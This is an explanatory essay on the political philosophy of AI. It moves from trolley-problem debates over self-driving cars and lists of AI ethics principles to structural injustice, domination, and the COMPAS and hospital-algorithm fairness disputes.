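# The Political Philosophy of AI: From Individual Dilemmas to Power, Institutions and Distribution

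## What political philosophy asks about a technology

Political philosophy studies how people should live together under common rules, and who may make and enforce those rules. The political philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI) applies this study to computer systems that now influence who gets a loan, what people read and how employers manage their staff. It began within AI ethics, where early writers mostly asked what a machine, an engineer or a company should do in a given case. From about 2018, a growing number of writers asked how AI changes social institutions, who holds power through it, and who gains and loses. Most of their concepts are much older than AI and come from arguments about constitutions, wages, housing and slavery.

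### Acting well and governing together

A doctor deciding whether to tell a patient a hard truth faces a moral problem, and she can make progress on it alone by thinking about what matters most in the case. A country deciding whether to permit abortion faces a political problem, because its citizens hold different religions and moralities, argument will not bring them all to agree, and yet one law must apply to everybody. They need to know who may settle the matter, by what procedure, and what the losing side can still demand. Bagg and Knight (2014), in *Legitimacy*, reduce the political question to why anyone may tell anyone else what to do. Being right about the best tax rate, for example, does not by itself give a person the authority to set it.

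Philosophers disagree about how much ethical and political questions differ. A utilitarian applies one principle, to maximise utility, to both private choices and constitutions, which makes political philosophy a branch of applied ethics. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) rejected this view, holding that the correct principle for anything depends on what kind of thing it is, so political institutions need their own principles (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *John Rawls*). The British philosopher Bernard Williams held that the first political question is how a state provides security and the conditions for cooperation, and that the state must then justify the way it does so (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Legitimacy*, 2010).

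### Three individualist framings

An individualist framing treats an ethical problem of AI as a matter of one decision, one system or one person's rights, apart from its social setting. Suppose a city's landlords buy a program that scores rental applicants. An ethicist might ask whether a landlord should reject a particular applicant because of a low score, or whether an engineer should refuse to release the program. A computer scientist might measure how often the program errs and whether it errs more for some groups than for others. A lawyer might take up the case of one applicant whose rights the program infringes, for example by using her private data or giving her no reason for the rejection.

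This work is worth doing, and sometimes it is enough. But the ethicist, the computer scientist and the lawyer could all finish it without asking why apartments are so scarce that a score decides who gets one, what happens to a person with a low score once every landlord uses the same program, or how a software firm came to set a housing rule for a whole city.

Some wrongs are also hard to see when we consider people one at a time. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) imagines an evenly divided electorate and someone able to sway each voter by a fraction of a per cent. No voter has much to complain of, yet the effect could easily decide the election. Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, describe an employer who secretly tracks what workers eat and how they exercise, and then serves them healthier lunches. Each worker benefits, so adding up individual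 harms and benefits may reveal nothing wrong, though most people would object. Appealing to rights does identify a wrong here, since each worker can complain of a breach of privacy, but it is much less useful for explaining what is wrong in the election case.

Individualist framings still have one advantage in that they usually identify someone who ought to act. It is harder to identify such a person when the fault lies in a whole set of institutions.

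### Rawls: principles for the basic structure

Rawls called the main institutions of a society, taken together, its "basic structure". They include the constitution, the legal system, the economy and the family. These institutions determine people's rights and much of their life chances, and they shape people's goals and characters. Few people can realistically leave their society, and the state enforces its rules with penalties. For these reasons, Rawls thought, the basic structure must be justifiable to everyone who lives under it.

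To find one, he used a thought experiment called the original position. Rawls (1971), in *Justice as Fairness*, imagines people who must agree on principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents, wealth or idea of a good life. In his later versions they act as representatives of real citizens, and the veil also hides race and gender, though they keep general knowledge of economics and psychology. Because they do not know what would favour them, they cannot tailor the principles to their own advantage. One objection is that no such agreement ever took place, so it can hardly bind anyone. Rawls agreed that it never took place, but replied that the thought experiment only brings together the limits on fair argument that people already accept, or could come to accept on reflection.

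Rawls argued that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives each person the same full set of basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions, whatever class they were born into, and the inequalities work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. He called this last condition the difference principle. The first principle takes priority over the second, so a government may not trade basic liberties for growth. It may not, for instance, exempt college students from a military draft on the ground that educated people raise output.

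The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference principle with four imaginary economies and the average lifetime income each would give to three groups.

| Group | Economy A | Economy B | Economy C | Economy D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least advantaged | 10,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Middle | 10,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Most advantaged | 10,000 | 80,000 | 150,000 | 500,000 |

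The principle selects C, where the least advantaged do best. If the groups are the same size, D produces more than twice as much total income as C, and a rule that maximised the average would select D. Strict equality would select A, which leaves everyone poorer than in C.

Rawls gave a different argument for each of his two principles. He defended the basic liberties by reasoning that no representative would risk a citizen's freedom of religion when she could secure it. He had to defend the difference principle against a stronger alternative, a society that guarantees the basic liberties, fair opportunity and a minimum income, and then maximises average utility. Rawls answered that people living at the minimum would suspect that their interests had been sacrificed to make the rich richer, and would withdraw from public life. That answer is partly a prediction about behaviour, and a reader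 who doubts it has reason to prefer the guaranteed minimum. Rawls also thought that taxes and welfare payments were not enough, because a welfare state leaves control of the economy with a few rich owners, who can then dominate politics. He favoured either a wide spread of productive property or a democratic socialism with worker-managed firms.

He added a rule, public reason, for argument among people who will go on disagreeing. It requires citizens, when they vote or act as officials on fundamental questions, to be able to justify their decisions by values and standards of evidence that all can reasonably accept. A judge who decided a marriage case by quoting Leviticus would break the rule, because citizens of other faiths or none cannot reasonably be expected to accept its authority. The duty is moral and carries no legal penalty.

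### Young: injustice without a culprit

The American political theorist Iris Marion Young accepted that justice concerns the basic structure but found that Rawls said little about what a structure is. *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young 2003) opens with Sandy, an invented single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer buys her run-down building to convert it into condominiums. An agent at an apartment-finding service goes out of his way to help her, but the few apartments near the mall cost too much, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She spends her savings on a down payment for a car so that she can live farther out, and settles on a one-bedroom apartment forty-five minutes' drive from work. Then she learns that the landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent, which she does not have, and she and her children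 face homelessness.

Sandy has done nothing foolish, and the landlord, the developer and the agent all kept to the law and to ordinary decency. Nor is her position bad luck like being struck by lightning, since a housing market like this one predictably leaves some people without a decent home. Young calls such a case structural injustice, meaning harm that comes to people through processes in which very many take part, most of them within accepted rules. In her account, a structure exists in what people do. Families prefer the suburbs because they expect better schools there, and their arrival helps to produce better schools. The city districts they leave grow poorer, which confirms the expectation and raises the rents that Sandy cannot pay. Past decisions also leave behind roads and rail lines that limit where anyone can live and still get to work.

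Ordinary blame does not fit this case well. Under what Young called the liability model, we look for the agent whose past act caused the harm, and finding the guilty usually clears everyone else. She kept that model for landlords who discriminate or let buildings rot. For the shortage itself, she proposed "political responsibility", a forward-looking duty to join with others in changing the process. This duty falls on everyone who takes part in the process, including those it harms. Critics may object that this makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. Young answered that the duty varies with a person's connection to the injustice and with their power, privilege and interest in changing it, and that it grows with the gravity of the wrong.

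That helps, though it leaves much to each person's judgement. Sandy's case also raises a problem for Young's claim that nobody in particular is to blame. She observed that many European countries do more than the United States to correct failures of the housing market. If a legislature could have prevented Sandy's plight at reasonable cost and did not, it seems to be to blame. Young's claim is more plausible for the people Sandy met than for the government that set their rules.

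### Pettit: the kindly master

In Persuasion's *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, the Princeton philosopher describes a slave in ancient Rome whose gentle and gullible master lets him do almost anything he likes. Pettit agrees with the Romans that the slave is not free, because everything he does requires his master's permission. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes, the slave would be free for as long as the master's mood lasted. The American colonists of the 1760s had a similar grievance. The British Parliament withdrew the Stamp Act, a tax on them, but in the same period declared its right to impose such taxes whenever it wished.

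In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one agent dominates another in a choice when it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will, whether or not it ever does. To interfere is to remove an option, replace it (for example by adding a penalty), misrepresent it, or credibly threaten any of these. An employer who could fire a worker for expressing her political opinions dominates her in that choice even if he lets her speak. Pettit holds that people need enough security in their basic liberties to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which does not require protection against every such power. Social norms can provide part of this security.

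Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Pettit for Persuasion, wondered how far this departs from liberalism, since John Stuart Mill had already objected to the power that English law gave husbands over wives. The philosopher Niko Kolodny raises a more searching challenge. His 2023 book argues that the wrong is subordination, or standing below another person in a social hierarchy. As Pettit describes the book, Kolodny's complaint covers inferior status as well as exposure to power, but it applies only between natural persons, because ranking a human being below a collective body would be a kind of category mistake. This matters for arguments about companies, because Pettit thinks a corporation can dominate its workers or customers, while on Kolodny's view a complaint of subordination would presumably have to be against the people who direct it.

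Domination also differs from structural injustice because it requires an agent who knows of its power. A housing shortage is not an agent, so it cannot dominate tenants, but it makes them easier to dominate because a tenant with nowhere else to go has good reason to fear her landlord.

### Power, legitimacy and authority

Suppose a city official wants to take over Sandy's old building and house homeless families there. She has power over the owner if she can make him give up the building. Lazar defines power over others as the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, by affecting their interests, their options, or their beliefs and desires. Whether the takeover serves a good end is a separate question from whether it is legitimate. Legitimacy depends on procedure: whether the official treats similar owners the same way, gives reasons, and lets the owner contest the decision.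 Authority depends on who is acting. A rich neighbour with private guards would have no right to take the building, even after giving the owner reasons, a hearing and an appeal.

Lazar calls the three tests "what", "how" and "who" for short. Not everyone divides the questions this way. Many philosophers call any authority "legitimate" if it really has the right to rule, while the sociologist Max Weber used the word for people's belief in that right. Most philosophers still distinguish legitimacy from justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls thought that institutions could be legitimate without being just, but not the reverse. Pettit allows both, since a state may impose a just order in an unacceptable way.

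### Where technology was

For a long time philosophers applied little of this to machines. Gabriel, in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), counts three mentions of technology in Rawls's main work, *A Theory of Justice*, and notes that the parties in the original position do not know their society's level of technology. Rawls treated technology as an outside development that just institutions must take into account. Karl Marx put technology at the centre of history, but on one prominent reading he held that it explains a society's economic relations and, through them, its laws and morals. That leaves little room to judge the technology or to choose another. An early exception was the American political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that people can judge machines and structures by the forms of power and authority they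 embody, as well as by their efficiency and side effects.

Winner distinguished devices whose design settles a dispute in a community from technologies that seem to require, or strongly favour, a particular kind of political relationship. His best-known example of the first kind is a set of about two hundred low overpasses on Long Island. He wrote that the New York planner Robert Moses built them low to keep Black residents of the city away. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later disputed this story, calling it "counterfactual" in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* and arguing that all parkways of the time had low bridges. The example is therefore poor evidence about Moses's intentions, but Winner's thesis does not depend on them, because a bridge too low for a bus keeps out people without cars even if nobody intended it to. Another of his examples is the mechanical tomato harvester, which University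 of California researchers developed from the late 1940s to replace picking by hand. Such a machine could help or harm growers and pickers without anyone having designed it against them, much as the housing market harmed Sandy although nobody had aimed it at her.

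## Up to 2019: crash dilemmas and lists of principles

In the second half of the 2010s, the best-known ethical question about AI was whom a self-driving car should hit if it could not avoid a crash. The question came from the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen, and the driver can steer it onto another track, where it will kill one. Most people think the driver may steer. Most also think that a surgeon may not kill a patient and use the organs to save five others, although the numbers are the same, and philosophers have spent half a century trying to explain the difference. Self-driving cars seemed to make this puzzle a practical problem for engineers, who would have to write the software before the crash.

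### The Moral Machine

In June 2016 a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened a website, the Moral Machine, that put such crashes to the public. Visitors saw drawings of two possible outcomes of an accident and clicked on the one they preferred. Each session had thirteen accidents. In one published example, a car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The site varied nine things: whether the possible victims were humans or pets, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were pedestrians or passengers, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

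Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, reported 39.61 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The participants were people who chose to visit the site, not a sample drawn by the researchers. The site was available in ten languages and let visitors share a summary of their choices online. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The team measured each preference as the difference between the probabilities of sparing each group. For age it was 0.49, meaning that visitors spared the young in roughly three of every four dilemmas that set them against the old. Visitors also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly.

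The team then grouped the 130 countries with at least a hundred respondents into three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America and some countries with French influence. The clusters differ mainly in how much weight people gave each consideration. Respondents in the East had a much weaker preference for sparing the young, and those in the South had a weaker preference than the others for sparing humans over pets. People in countries with greater economic inequality also distinguished more sharply between characters of high and low status.

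The sample is an obvious weakness, since only 27% of the visitors who gave their details were women, and most were college-educated people in their twenties and thirties. This may matter less than it seems, because the order of the preferences barely changed when the team reweighted the American answers to match the American population. The form of the question is a bigger problem. Every drawing showed for certain who would die, which no car could know, and visitors could only choose between victims. Someone who thought a car should ignore age could express that opinion only by following a rule that took no account of who the victims were, such as always driving straight on.

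Awad and colleagues argued that designers need such data because people will not buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant. They did not want public opinion to settle the matter. In 2017 a German government commission had ruled out choosing victims by age, and Awad and colleagues wrote only that a government adopting such a rule must be ready to explain itself when a car kills a child. But a government also owes an explanation to the people whom its rule puts at risk. No homeless person could reasonably accept a law justified by the fact that most visitors to a website would rather save an executive. The forty million choices recorded on the site cannot justify such a law, because people made them in private and never had to answer anyone who disagreed. According to Nyholm's *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023), the philosopher John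 Harris similarly objected that a society should decide matters of life and death through slow moral and legal deliberation, not through gut reactions to cartoons.

### Himmelreich: a moral answer to a political problem

Himmelreich (2018), who later wrote with Lim on structural injustice, raised four objections in *Never Mind the Trolley* to putting trolley cases at the centre of the ethics of self-driving cars. One is that the cases may not be technically possible. A trolley case needs an unavoidable crash and a driver with enough control to choose the victim. If the car's systems have failed together, it lacks that control. A working car moving slowly has that control, but the harms are unequal, because hitting a pedestrian may kill them while hitting a wall would only injure the passenger. At a speed that would kill the passenger too, the car probably has too little control left. Himmelreich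 offered this only as a worry, because it depends on engineering facts that he could not settle. He did not rely on the more common objection that such crashes are rare, because even rare crashes will happen over enough miles and programmers must prepare for them.

He also pointed out that trolley cases suit a machine that follows explicit principles, whereas engineers increasingly train neural networks on examples, and the behavior of such networks is hard to explain. Another objection is that judgments about trolley cases are weak evidence for general principles. The right choice in one case may be wrong in the next, when the people are older or one of them caused the danger. Principles for choosing between certain deaths may give no guidance about small risks of death. And our intuitions may be least reliable in bizarre situations that none of us has faced.

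The remaining objection is political. In a trolley case, we consider what one person would do and then look for a moral theory to justify her choice. But a car's software affects everyone on the road, and argument is unlikely to resolve their moral disagreements. In Himmelreich's words, "what we in fact face is a social choice", which calls for compromise. It resembles a country's decision about abortion more than a doctor's decision about whether to tell a patient a hard truth. In the Justice Everywhere interview *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, he added that philosophers had often followed an agenda set by public discussion.

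### One rule for every crosswalk

Himmelreich proposed that ethicists study ordinary driving instead, such as a left turn across traffic or the approach to a crosswalk with a poor view. Human drivers slow down by feel, but a manufacturer has to set exactly how much a car slows down, or leave that to a training process. Every car with that software will then do the same at every crosswalk.

Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose that approaching a crosswalk more slowly adds one second to a trip and lowers the chance of hitting somebody from three in 100 million to two in 100 million. A person who drives through 100 crosswalks a day would lose less than two minutes a day and prevent one collision in about 2,700 years, so she has no reason to think hard about it. A fleet of 10,000 cars makes a million such crossings a day. Each year, the same rule would delay its passengers by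 a total of about 100,000 hours and prevent three or four collisions. Someone has to decide whether preventing those collisions is worth the delay, which falls mostly on people other than those spared injury.

Moral theory alone will not determine the right speed, and the decision could be shared out in several ways. A regulator could set a minimum standard of safety, which would restrict economic freedom somewhat. The state could make manufacturers share what their cars have learned, which would weaken their intellectual property and perhaps their customers' privacy. Or buyers could choose for themselves, though Himmelreich expected this to be less safe because people also buy cars for reasons other than safety. He also considered letting a passenger who is late for a meeting pay for the car to drive more aggressively, but that would put a price on other people's safety, including that of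 pedestrians who have no part in the transaction.

The law can also distort the choice. American courts base damages for a death partly on the income that the victim's dependants have lost, so hitting a rich person costs a manufacturer more than hitting a poor one. A company that wanted the same legal risk everywhere would have its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods. The poor would then be less safe than the rich, even if no car faced a dilemma and no engineer intended harm. Copying human drivers would not solve this, since studies have found that they yield differently to pedestrians according to race, age and income.

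A death in March 2018 supports Himmelreich's choice of examples. A self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the street, the first time such a car had killed a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software's designers had made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The failures were in the company's preparation and in the rules that let it test on public streets, and the car never faced a choice between victims.

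### What survives of the trolley

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) defended the comparison. He argued that trolley cases can be informative even if no car ever meets one, just as the ideal gas law is informative about real gases although no gas is ideal. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding toward a crowd. A self-driving car could brake and let him hit the crowd, or accelerate into him, killing him and saving the crowd. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake, which suggests that killing differs morally from letting die and that "avoid harm" is an incomplete instruction.

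He replied to the objection about risk with the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty, on which the car should pick the act with the highest expected value, Σ cr(ωᵢ)u(xᵢ). Here cr(ωᵢ) is the car's degree of belief that the world is in state ωᵢ (for example, that a pedestrian is about to step out), and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of what the act would bring about in that state. Trolley cases can help us work out the values, which the calculation needs, though not the probabilities. This is a good reply for anyone who can express the wrongness of killing as a number. It is less help to someone who believes in an absolute duty not to kill. If that duty ruled out every small risk of killing, the car could never drive at all. If it doesn't, she needs a principle about risk that the trolley cases do not supply.

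Keeling gave up on using trolley cases to design algorithms that take in a crash and return the permitted actions, as some philosophers had done. Derek Leben's algorithm, which borrowed from Rawls, selected the action that gives the person with the worst odds the best chance of survival. Keeling agreed that real cars lack the information to run such an algorithm, and that engineers do not build them that way. He thought philosophers should instead explain which considerations matter, and then work with engineers and other interested people on the design.

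Keeling was least persuasive on the political objection. He agreed that a rule for cars needs broad acceptance but argued that this is not enough, because a society might agree on something immoral. He also noted that laws against murder and theft rest partly on moral arguments and that most people accept them. But people accept those laws because nearly everyone agrees about murder and theft, and they do not agree about swerving. Keeling also took "social choice" in its technical sense, in which a formula turns everybody's preferences into a single ranking. Himmelreich had instead asked for a compromise among people who disagree, and legislators can use moral arguments to reach one. Keeling's warning about immoral majorities is a stronger objection to treating the Moral Machine's averages as policy than to Himmelreich's view. Keeling concluded that the problem is only partly one of social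 choice, which Himmelreich could accept with little change to his position.

Others have reached practical rules that make the choice of victims less important. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Davnall (2019) argued from the physics of tyres that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how little the car would know. In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2022) started from the view that one should divert the trolley, but still concluded that a car should not swerve if this puts others at risk, because of how moral and legal responsibilities are shared on the road. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) found a kind of trolley problem in ordinary traffic, where a car is always distributing risk among the people around it. For example, a car that keeps farther from a truck may have to pass closer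 to a cyclist.

That last view seems right, and it leaves trolley cases a modest role. Thought experiments can show that the number of people harmed is not all that matters. They also helped to reveal a conflict in surveys by the Moral Machine's researchers, where people wanted other people's cars to minimise total harm but their own to protect whoever was inside. Himmelreich counted this among the uses of trolley cases, and it is also a reason not to let car buyers choose the rule their cars follow in a crash. But no thought experiment can settle who should set that rule. Governments have long divided risk between strangers. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (Gibea and Uszkai, 2026) gives the example of bull bars, the rigid metal frames on the front of some cars. By regulating them, the European Union moved some of the danger from pedestrians to the people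 inside the car. Driverless cars are now on the streets of San Francisco, and Gibea and Uszkai side with Himmelreich because nearly all the situations these cars meet are mundane.

### Eighty-four lists of principles

Companies and governments were writing principles for AI while philosophers argued about crashes. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) surveys 84 documents that set out ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom accounted for more than a third, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compares 21 major guidelines in more detail, and the 2020 journal version covers 22. Their length ranged from 75 words, by Microsoft, to more than 100,000, by an association of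 engineers.

| Theme | Share of the 84 documents | Share of the 21 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 71% |
| Justice and fairness | 81% | 81% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 81% |
| Privacy | 56% | 81% |
| Sustainability | 17% | 71% |
| Solidarity | 7% | 48% |

The two surveys roughly agree on the top of the table but differ widely at the bottom, mostly because they grouped principles differently. Hagendorff put sustainability in one category with well-being and the common good, and solidarity in one with inclusion and social cohesion. A document could therefore count toward "solidarity" by recommending inclusive design, even if it never mentioned sharing wealth. Jobin and colleagues used narrower categories, so their figure of six documents out of 84 is a better measure of how rarely the documents discussed the distribution of gains and losses. The few that did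 called for a strong social safety net or for redistributing the benefits of AI.

Even writers who endorsed the same popular principles disagreed about what those principles required. For transparency, some wanted companies to publish source code and others wanted explanations in plain language. Data protection offices mostly favoured outside audits, while companies tended to propose technical solutions. Some recommendations also conflict. A company that gathers larger and more varied data to reduce bias, for example, will find it harder to give each person control over her own data. Jobin and colleagues found no clear account of which principle should take priority in such a conflict, or of who should enforce any of them. The documents covered what AI should do at length but barely addressed the political question of who has the authority to decide.

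Hagendorff also listed what the guidelines left out. Only the Montréal Declaration took up democratic control of AI, and only a 2018 report by the research institute AI Now discussed hidden inputs such as energy and the low-paid work of labelling data and moderating content. He noticed that the most common themes were those for which engineers already had technical tools, such as software that tests a model for bias. In his view, most guidelines treated each system as an isolated object for experts to repair, with little attention to the social relations around it. This is the individualist framing again, now adopted by institutions. A landlord's tenant-scoring program could satisfy every principle in such a guideline while apartments remained just as scarce.

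He wrongly reported that none of the guidelines discussed existential threats from AI. The Asilomar Principles of 2017, which are in his sample, call for planning against catastrophic and existential risks. He added that "real" experts generally found the idea of strong AI rather absurd, but that opinion looks much less credible today.

The lists kept coming, and by 2022 *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) could review 200 of them.

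### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

Hagendorff concluded that guidelines mostly do not change what people in the industry do. A company that breaks its own principles may damage its reputation but seldom faces other consequences. He suspected that this weakness was part of the guidelines' appeal, because companies could use them to suggest to legislators that the industry could govern itself without new laws. Critics called this "ethics washing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies advertise green values while they continue to pollute.

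The standard example is Google's ethics council, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which the company announced on 26 March 2019. Its eight outside members were to meet four times that year and advise Google on difficult questions about AI. They included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than two thousand Google employees signed a petition for her removal, citing her statements on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

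The episode shows more about Google's authority over the council than about whether the company meant to mislead anybody, since the council did not last long enough to prove either useful or a sham. Google chose the members, decided what they would advise on, and could close the council at will. Nobody outside the company had a right to object, and a council of wiser or less controversial people would have had the same defect.

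By then some critics had begun to treat "ethics" itself as a trick. Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, replied to them in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). She accepted that companies were using the language of ethics to avoid regulation. But she argued that the critics had let the companies define the word, and so either confused moral philosophy with ethics boards and voluntary codes or dismissed it as an ivory-tower rival to political action. She saw moral philosophy as a form of inquiry, which can be used to examine whether a company should regulate itself at all.

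She was right, as the protest at Google illustrates. The employees who signed the petition were making a moral argument, and so is anyone who says that a company owes the public more than good publicity. But her reply has a limit, because careful moral reasoning can show that an advisory board is inadequate without giving anyone the power to replace it.

The later history of company principles supports part of the critics' case. In June 2018, after employees protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, Google listed uses of AI that it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 it deleted the list. People who relied on that promise had depended on Google's goodwill, as Pettit's slave depends on his master's. By 2026 the companies building the most capable models relied more on safety frameworks, in which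 a company says what dangerous abilities it will test for and what precautions it will take if it finds them. The companies write these frameworks themselves, but some governments have added legal requirements. A California law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 forbids certain uses of AI, including scoring citizens by their social behaviour.

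## 2016 to 2022: from biased algorithms to unjust social structures

Fairness appeared on most of the lists of principles, and computer scientists already had ways to measure it. In 2016 a dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal courts, showed that these measures could conflict. COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, turning the defendant's criminal record and answers to a questionnaire into a score from 1 to 10. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

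### The dispute over COMPAS

Reporters at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 and checked which defendants the police arrested again within two years. They counted anyone who scored above "low" as flagged. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these results for about 6,150 Black and white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
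|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flagged | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders whom the tool missed | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, it flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that flagged defendants reoffended at nearly the same rate in both groups, so a flag meant much the same thing for both. According to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, the company called its calculations proprietary and would not share them, and defendants could rarely find out what their scores were based on.

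Both sides had described the scores correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool whose flags are equally reliable for both must have different error rates for them. Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people each. Half of group A and a fifth of group B will reoffend. In each group, 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and it flags 60% of the reoffenders.

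| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 300 of 500 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

A person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to receive a flag in group A as in group B. Chouldechova's formula shows where the difference comes from:

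FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, p is the group's reoffending rate, PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. In the example, PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 for both groups. Only p/(1 − p) differs, at 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. In the Broward County data, the reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Some critics thought ProPublica had counted too many people as flagged, but Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at a stricter cutoff.

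A court could require equal error rates instead. Suppose the tool still caught 60% of reoffenders but wrongly flagged 40% of non-reoffenders in both groups. It would then wrongly flag 320 people in group B, 240 more than before, without reducing the number wrongly flagged in group A. Only 27% of those flagged in group B would reoffend, against 60% in group A, so a judge who knew this would have good reason to take a flag less seriously when the defendant came from group B.

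Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. They considered three conditions. In each group, a score of 30% should mean that 30% of the people with that score reoffend. Reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should non-reoffenders. A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate, and it can come close only if one of those is nearly true. The proof holds however the scores are produced, so a county that returned to judges' estimates of risk would face the same conflict.

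### What a fairness measure takes for granted

Chouldechova wrote that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The same scores can harm or help people depending on what officials do with them. Using the numbers in the table, if a flag adds ten months to a sentence, the non-reoffenders in group A will serve four extra months on average and those in group B one. If, with the same numbers, a flag instead brings a place in a job-training programme, the non-reoffenders in group A will get more help than those in group B, so those in group B may be the ones who complain.

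The measures also take the reoffending rates as given. ProPublica and Northpointe both counted arrests, since nobody can count the crimes that police never discover. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, its residents will be arrested more often for the same conduct. Himmelreich and Lim point out that crime data therefore reflect policing as well as crime. In *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice* (2021), Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks object that researchers usually judge fairness on a fixed dataset and so leave out how people and institutions will respond to the tool. For example, a defendant who loses her job while in jail awaiting trial may become more likely to reoffend.

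The measures are still useful despite these criticisms. The public learned from ProPublica's error rates who was harmed by the tool's mistakes. But a court that picks one measure decides whose complaint matters most, such as that of a defendant it detained needlessly or that of someone robbed by a defendant it released. The court can use statistics to work out how many people will have each complaint, but not how to weigh the complaints. One of the two ways to resolve the conflict between the measures is to have equal reoffending rates across groups, but those rates depend on schools, jobs and policing, which the designer of a score does not control.

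### The health-care algorithm

Many American hospitals use software to choose patients for programmes that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. It did not use race, but among patients it scored at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

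This happened because the software predicted what patients would cost, assuming that sicker patients cost more. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost is an efficient summary of need because many datasets contain it and it requires no cleaning. The software passed a test much like the one Northpointe had appealed to, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. An accurate forecast of spending would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

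To see how much this mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Some later accounts misstate these figures. In a draft of their chapter, for example, Himmelreich and Lim write that more than 46% of Black patients should have received the help and only 17.7% did. This cannot be right, because only 3% of all patients scored above the cutoff. By a rough calculation from the study's numbers, the software selected between 4% and 5% of Black patients, and the simulation would have selected about 12%.

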